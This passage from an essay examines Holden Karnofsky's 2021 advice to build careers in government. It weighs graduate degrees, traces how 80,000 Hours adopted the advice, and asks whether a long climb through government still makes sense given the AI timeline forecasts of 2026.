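The conversions began only in June 2026, so it is too early to tell from the record of dismissals which side is right. The rule also faces legal challenges, which the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* examines. The loss of appeal rights alone makes the career riskier for someone who plans to give unwelcome advice.

### Whether to get a degree first

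Karnofsky suggests trying a junior role before committing to graduate school, because students can spend a long time there without learning much about the career. For the American executive branch, however, most people who advised 80,000 Hours thought it was better to get a graduate degree before taking an entry-level job, because the degree allows faster progress to senior posts.

Karnofsky and 80,000 Hours disagree less than it seems, because 80,000 Hours also recognises the risk he describes and suggests a junior role or internship as a check. Its *US policy master's degrees* calls it a common pitfall to go straight from college to graduate school with little idea of what to work on. Working first also makes applicants more competitive for the best policy programmes. 80,000 Hours thinks a policy master's often offers a better balance of benefits and costs than a law degree or a doctorate.

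The value of a graduate degree also depends on the institution. Congressional staff don't strictly need one, but federal agencies and think tanks often care more about formal credentials. Think tanks often have junior staff, and senior staff with advanced degrees, but few people in between, so a researcher without a degree may have no position to be promoted into. The Presidential Management Fellows programme recruited only people with graduate degrees, so its end removed one benefit of having one, though agencies can still hire people with these degrees through other routes.

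Linch, a commenter on the Forum, questioned whether conventional success was worth pursuing at all. Among the longtermists Linch knew, more than 60 per cent of those with doctorates from top programmes regretted completing them, and more than 80 per cent of those with medical degrees regretted theirs. Linch presented these figures as anecdotal, did not say how many people they covered, and thought that effective altruists outside the San Francisco Bay Area probably valued doctorates more. Linch also noted that many of them did research on longtermist questions, where conventional success may be a weaker signal. Their regrets are weak evidence about the value of a two-year policy master's for someone who wants to work in a federal agency.

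Karnofsky replied that he had not meant to tell people to collect impressive credentials. He is sceptical of advanced degrees unless someone is confident they want a career that requires one. But he said formal credentials seem crucial for some aptitudes, particularly academia and political and bureaucratic work. Another commenter, Max Daniel, thought that learning a lot and impressing the people around you mattered much more than having the credential, except in careers that demand it.

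Much of American government seems to be such an exception. For someone aiming at a federal agency, the most sensible order is probably to start with an internship or one to two years in a junior job, then get a policy master's if the work still appeals. An aide who is happy in Congress can put off the degree until they want to move to an agency or a think tank.

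## Who took up the advice, and whether there is time to follow it

A junior job followed by a policy master's can take four years, and most of the climb to a senior post comes after that. That is a long time for people who think the most important decisions about AI will come soon. Many of them now encounter the advice in some form, because it has spread well beyond Karnofsky's essay.

### How 80,000 Hours adopted it

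In the comments under the essay, a member of 80,000 Hours' staff called the framework useful and agreed with the vast majority of what Karnofsky said about which talents to develop, but thought he might put more weight on personal fit than the nonprofit did. The staff member also conceded that 80,000 Hours' own five career categories were too broad and often overshadowed by its list of priority paths. Karnofsky's aptitudes were more specific and came with practical tests, and the staff member could imagine adapting some of them.

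80,000 Hours called Karnofsky's perspective on career advice "very different" from its own when it announced the August 2021 podcast in *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*. In 2023 it launched a series of articles on useful skills, and wrote that Karnofsky's essay and discussions with him had partly inspired the focus on skills. It also wrote that it broadly agreed with the essay. These statements are the best evidence of his influence because they come from the people he influenced.

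On its page about policy and political skills, 80,000 Hours repeats Karnofsky's two questions about being on track almost word for word. In *The most useful skills for making a difference*, it reuses his example of a fairly good programmer who is also a fairly good manager and so can lead software engineers. It also adopts his argument about variance, telling readers that the skills it lists probably differ little in usefulness, while a person's fit for them probably differs a lot. In August 2026 the list still began with getting things done in large institutions, particularly national governments.

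80,000 Hours also widened the advice beyond the one main route Karnofsky described, which is to join an institution and rise through it. It added a route that starts with expertise, and it notes that people with impressive records in business, consulting or law sometimes enter government at senior levels. It covers jobs that influence government from outside, in think tanks, advocacy groups, journalism and universities, and says that people often move between these and government. For readers interested in AI, it recommends considering policy work inside AI companies, including compliance and corporate governance. Several of these routes take much less time than rising through the ranks.

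The agreement between Karnofsky and 80,000 Hours is not independent confirmation that the advice is right. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helped to run, was the largest funder of 80,000 Hours in 2021. The funding did not prevent open disagreement, as Todd's and Wiblin's objections show. But a funder's ideas are likely to get a sympathetic hearing, and people at the two organisations had many acquaintances in common.

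80,000 Hours was still circulating the original advice in April 2025. Its *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work* (2025), a compilation of career advice from 16 podcast guests, opens with Karnofsky's 2021 interview and includes his answer on how to tell whether a government career is going well.

### Use in AI governance

A researcher with about three years of full-time experience in AI governance later posted a list of aptitudes for the field on the Forum. One of them, "political and bureaucratic aptitudes", almost certainly comes from Karnofsky, who used the same name. The researcher defines it as advancing into a high-leverage role in or near a key government, AI lab or other institution, and helping it make decisions that lead to good outcomes from advanced AI. Karnofsky's definition has the same structure and much of the same wording, but refers to the World Bank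 instead of AI labs and the long-run future instead of advanced AI.

The researcher connected the advice to AI, which Karnofsky's passage does not do, and listed useful skills, including understanding how the institution really works, social skills, professionalism and project management. Credentials matter to different degrees. A master's helps with some think tanks, and a doctorate brings formal seniority at some AI labs. The researcher was less confident about this part of the list than about the research aptitudes, having mostly done research.

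The Horizon Institute's guide to testing fit for policy careers has much in common with Karnofsky's advice, but resemblance alone is weaker evidence of influence, since most careers advisers would tell people to try the work before committing to it.

It is much harder to find out what readers did. Linch had shared the essay with interns, and another commenter blamed it for leading them to carry on with life as normal for a while. Neither Karnofsky nor 80,000 Hours seems to have published figures on how many people entered government because of the advice, or how far they got. Even a count would be hard to interpret, because many people who read about government careers are already considering one.

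### What Karnofsky recommended later

Karnofsky's early writing on AI suggested there was time for a long career. In *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, from February 2023, he repeated an earlier estimate that AI able to automate scientific and technological progress would more likely than not arrive this century, with a more than 10 per cent chance of it coming within about 15 years. Someone who accepted those odds could reasonably expect to have ten years to rise through a ministry before such AI arrived.

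In the same list, Karnofsky split the 2021 category in two. One part covers jobs in government and in think tanks that advise it, where the aim is to give officials good advice on AI. The other covers jobs in politics, such as campaign work and polling analysis, where the aim is to get sensible people into power. He thought political jobs suited generalists with a clear view of which politicians to help. He thought government work suited generalists too, but warned that it "probably takes a long time to have impact". He suggested other technology posts in government as a way into AI later, because he expected governments to give AI more attention. This is narrower than his 2021 advice to take essentially any job at the institution. He also singled out work on understanding AI in other countries, particularly those that might develop major AI projects and are hard to learn about.

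By January 2024, Karnofsky could list specific openings: engineering and security jobs at the UK government's AI Safety Institute, fellowships leading into US policy, safety roles at three AI companies and a few posts at METR. Many of the jobs served one plan, in which evaluators test advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, the results trigger required precautions, and governments eventually enforce those precautions internationally. An engineer could help with the testing as soon as they joined, without first needing a decade of promotions.

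He went further in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, after he had joined Anthropic. He said AI safety now had plenty of work with clear goals, where people could tell whether they had succeeded. He told listeners not to assume that the thing to do would always be "climbing random ladders in the government" or persuading others to agree with them. He also thought the field was investing slightly too much in policy, especially federal policy. The political environment did not seem hospitable to him, and any improvement might have little to do with the work people were then doing.

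These remarks are milder in context. Karnofsky called the policy work good and was talking about where a few additional people should go. In the same interview, he said he saw no way to reduce the risk from AI to a low level without government policy playing an important role. His view of fit had barely changed, and he still advised people to choose among roughly equally promising options according to where they would thrive.

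The main change was in what newcomers could do immediately. The essay, written partly in response to a shortage of relevant jobs, advised people to build skills until one came up. In 2025 Karnofsky told most people who wanted to work on AI safety to look through the organisations with openings, find one they liked and apply.

Karnofsky works at Anthropic, his wife is its president, and in the interview he argued at length for working at companies like it. His preference for technical projects over federal policy suits an AI company that is hiring. But he also suggested that job seekers lean somewhat towards nonprofits, because companies have so many vacancies that they would otherwise dominate the search. His reason for the shift, that researchers can now run experiments on capable AI systems, also applies regardless of who employs him.

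He also raised a doubt about influence on policy. 80,000 Hours records him saying that giving a government more options isn't neutral, because nobody can know who will be in power when it uses them. Most policies also tend to either concentrate or spread control of AI, and he sees dangers in both. He applied similar doubts to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, so these doubts are not a reason to prefer that work to government.

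### Whether crises reward seniority

In the comments under the essay in 2021, Linch questioned Karnofsky's assumption that becoming excellent takes many years. Linch argued that for the things longtermists care about, a lot of exceptional success comes from short, extremely intense periods of work. Early cryptocurrency traders, Linch said, did well because they were talented, saw the opportunity and rearranged their lives to take it. During the pandemic, the independent modeller Youyang Gu and several amateur forecasters did better, in Linch's judgement, than most established experts doing similar work. Linch also cited Patrick McKenzie's work with VaccinateCA, a volunteer project that helped Californians find vaccine doses. In AI safety, Linch thought that fairly junior people were doing much of the most important work.

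On this view, a crisis over AI would mostly reward generally competent people willing to drop everything and do hard work outside their speciality. The best preparation might be to practise on smaller emergencies. But Linch cautioned that people who constantly work in crisis mode may be too absorbed in their work to notice great opportunities.

Linch also gave some counter-evidence. Established experts developed the mRNA vaccines, and McKenzie and many of the successful traders had already been outstanding at something related. Max Daniel added that people can get better with practice at spotting such openings and at being willing to change their lives for them.

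Karnofsky accepted that people can succeed quickly in new and neglected areas, including the AI safety research of the time, but he was less sure that the most important work would be like that. He expected a crisis over AI to create openings for senior people in government and AI labs, people who could run large projects, and people with large audiences or years of experience with large AI models. He did not expect generalists to get these openings, however hard they were willing to work. He didn't think most people needed to practise dropping everything, though he thought they should avoid becoming too attached to a job to leave it. He also accepted that a field where people can reach the top unusually quickly could be an excellent choice.

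The pandemic examples fit both views, because they mostly involve work that needed nobody's permission. Gu could publish a forecast from home, but he could not have approved a vaccine. Many decisions in AI governance, like vaccine approval, require official authority. An outsider can write a better definition of a linked data centre than the one in the November 2026 chip rule, but only the government can put it into force.

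This supports Karnofsky's view that people need a position, but not necessarily that it must be a senior one. Frances Kelsey did not need a promotion to hold up thalidomide. Someone short of time could usefully ask which posts have authority over AI decisions and how soon they could get one.

### A ten-year climb against the 2026 forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, greatly strengthened the objection in November 2026. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

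Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been under 4 per cent in even their most aggressive model.

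Someone who joins a government in January 2027 and takes ten years to reach an influential post will get there in 2037. If the forecast is right, that is about a decade after AI overtakes the best human AI researchers. Even a reader who started in 2021, when the essay appeared, would not reach the ten-year mark until 2031.

The forecast could easily be wrong. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at roughly 65 per cent of the pace in the group's own scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. Kokotajlo then moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). These frequent revisions show that the group responds to evidence, but its latest date alone is not a sound basis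 for planning a career.

The forecast can affect a person's choice even if they do not fully accept it. Suppose a student is choosing between a government career and an AI job available now, and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that governments will have made the most important AI decisions before the student could reach a senior post. If the junior years in government gave no influence, the senior post would need to offer more than four times the influence of the AI job to be the better bet. If those years gave half as much influence as the AI job, the senior post would need to offer a little over twice as much. Both figures would be higher if the comparison included anything the AI job might lead to later.

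Much therefore depends on how much a junior official can do, which varies by job. Junior staff seem to have more influence in Congress than in most places. 80,000 Hours quotes Senator Ted Kennedy's estimate that staff do 95 per cent of the detailed work of drafting and negotiating bills. A junior aide told 80,000 Hours that chiefs of staff are often too busy managing people to research policy, so they defer to junior colleagues who have the time.

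### Students, officials and outside experts

Short timelines give a student a reason to choose a first job for its subject as well as for where it leads. A post with a legislator who works on AI, or a fellowship that leads to such a post, seems better than a more prestigious post on an unrelated subject. Long degrees also become harder to justify. When it launched its skills series in 2023, 80,000 Hours wrote that the decision to do a doctorate in machine learning did not depend much on AI timelines, because career capital adds so much to later impact. But a five-year doctorate started in 2027 would end in 2032, and a student who believed the November forecast would have little reason to start one. A two-year master's is a closer call, particularly if the student can work part-time in Washington while studying.

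A mid-career official is in a much better position. Someone who entered government in 2016 already has much of what the ten-year climb is supposed to provide, including colleagues in other departments and knowledge of how decisions get made. They still have to take the last step in Karnofsky's plan, a transfer to a part of the institution that handles AI. That could take months, and they could start learning about AI beforehand. These officials probably have the most to gain from the 2021 advice now, even though Karnofsky wrote it for people early in their careers.

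Outside experts can skip most of the years it takes to rise through government. Someone who has designed AI chips or tested AI systems for dangerous abilities has knowledge that a generalist official would need years to acquire. 80,000 Hours describes two ways in for such people, which are entering at a senior level and the TechCongress fellowship for mid-career technology professionals. Experts can also advise from a think tank without joining the government. They will often lack an official's sense of which proposals can get through review by several departments, so experts and officials would do well to work together.

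Careers advice has been moving in this direction. *The US AI policy landscape* already contained separate advice for readers who expect the key decisions soon, which now includes anyone who accepts the November forecast. In May 2026 Benjamin Todd released a rewritten edition of 80,000 Hours' career guide, and discussed AI careers that day on The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*. 80,000 Hours had promised a large new section on AI's risks and how people could help steer the technology. In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky said that he loses interest in projects with very long and speculative payoffs when he could work on AI instead. He was talking about causes such as falling birth rates, but a government career that doesn't involve AI until its third decade has some of the same drawbacks.

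### The case for still entering government

The forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Lifland and colleagues want a slowdown that starts with an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Companies could start a pause themselves, but governments would have to negotiate the agreement, check compliance and deal with violations. If governments succeeded, people would have more time to build government careers, which look most valuable in some of these futures because officials who understood AI would be in greater demand.

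Governments would still have to decide, after a superhuman AI researcher arrived, who may use such systems, whether to let companies build more powerful ones, and what to do about people who lose their jobs. AI that could do an analyst's work would not automatically gain the legal authority to sign a rule. Officials might rely heavily on AI advice by then, and much of the junior work could disappear, but someone already in government would be better placed than someone still applying.

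Karnofsky's 2025 doubts about federal policy are also somewhat out of date. The federal government has since written detailed rules on AI chips, so officials have AI decisions to influence. This doesn't show that the people who entered in 2025 affected them.

These arguments support getting into a relevant office soon. They give much weaker support to the original suggestion that advancing on almost any track is a good start, because that assumed people would have years to move to a relevant one. Someone who expects AI to develop slowly can still follow the 2021 version, but anyone who takes the November forecast seriously should probably try for AI posts inside and outside government at the same time, and accept an unrelated government job only if there is a realistic prospect of moving to AI work within a year or two.
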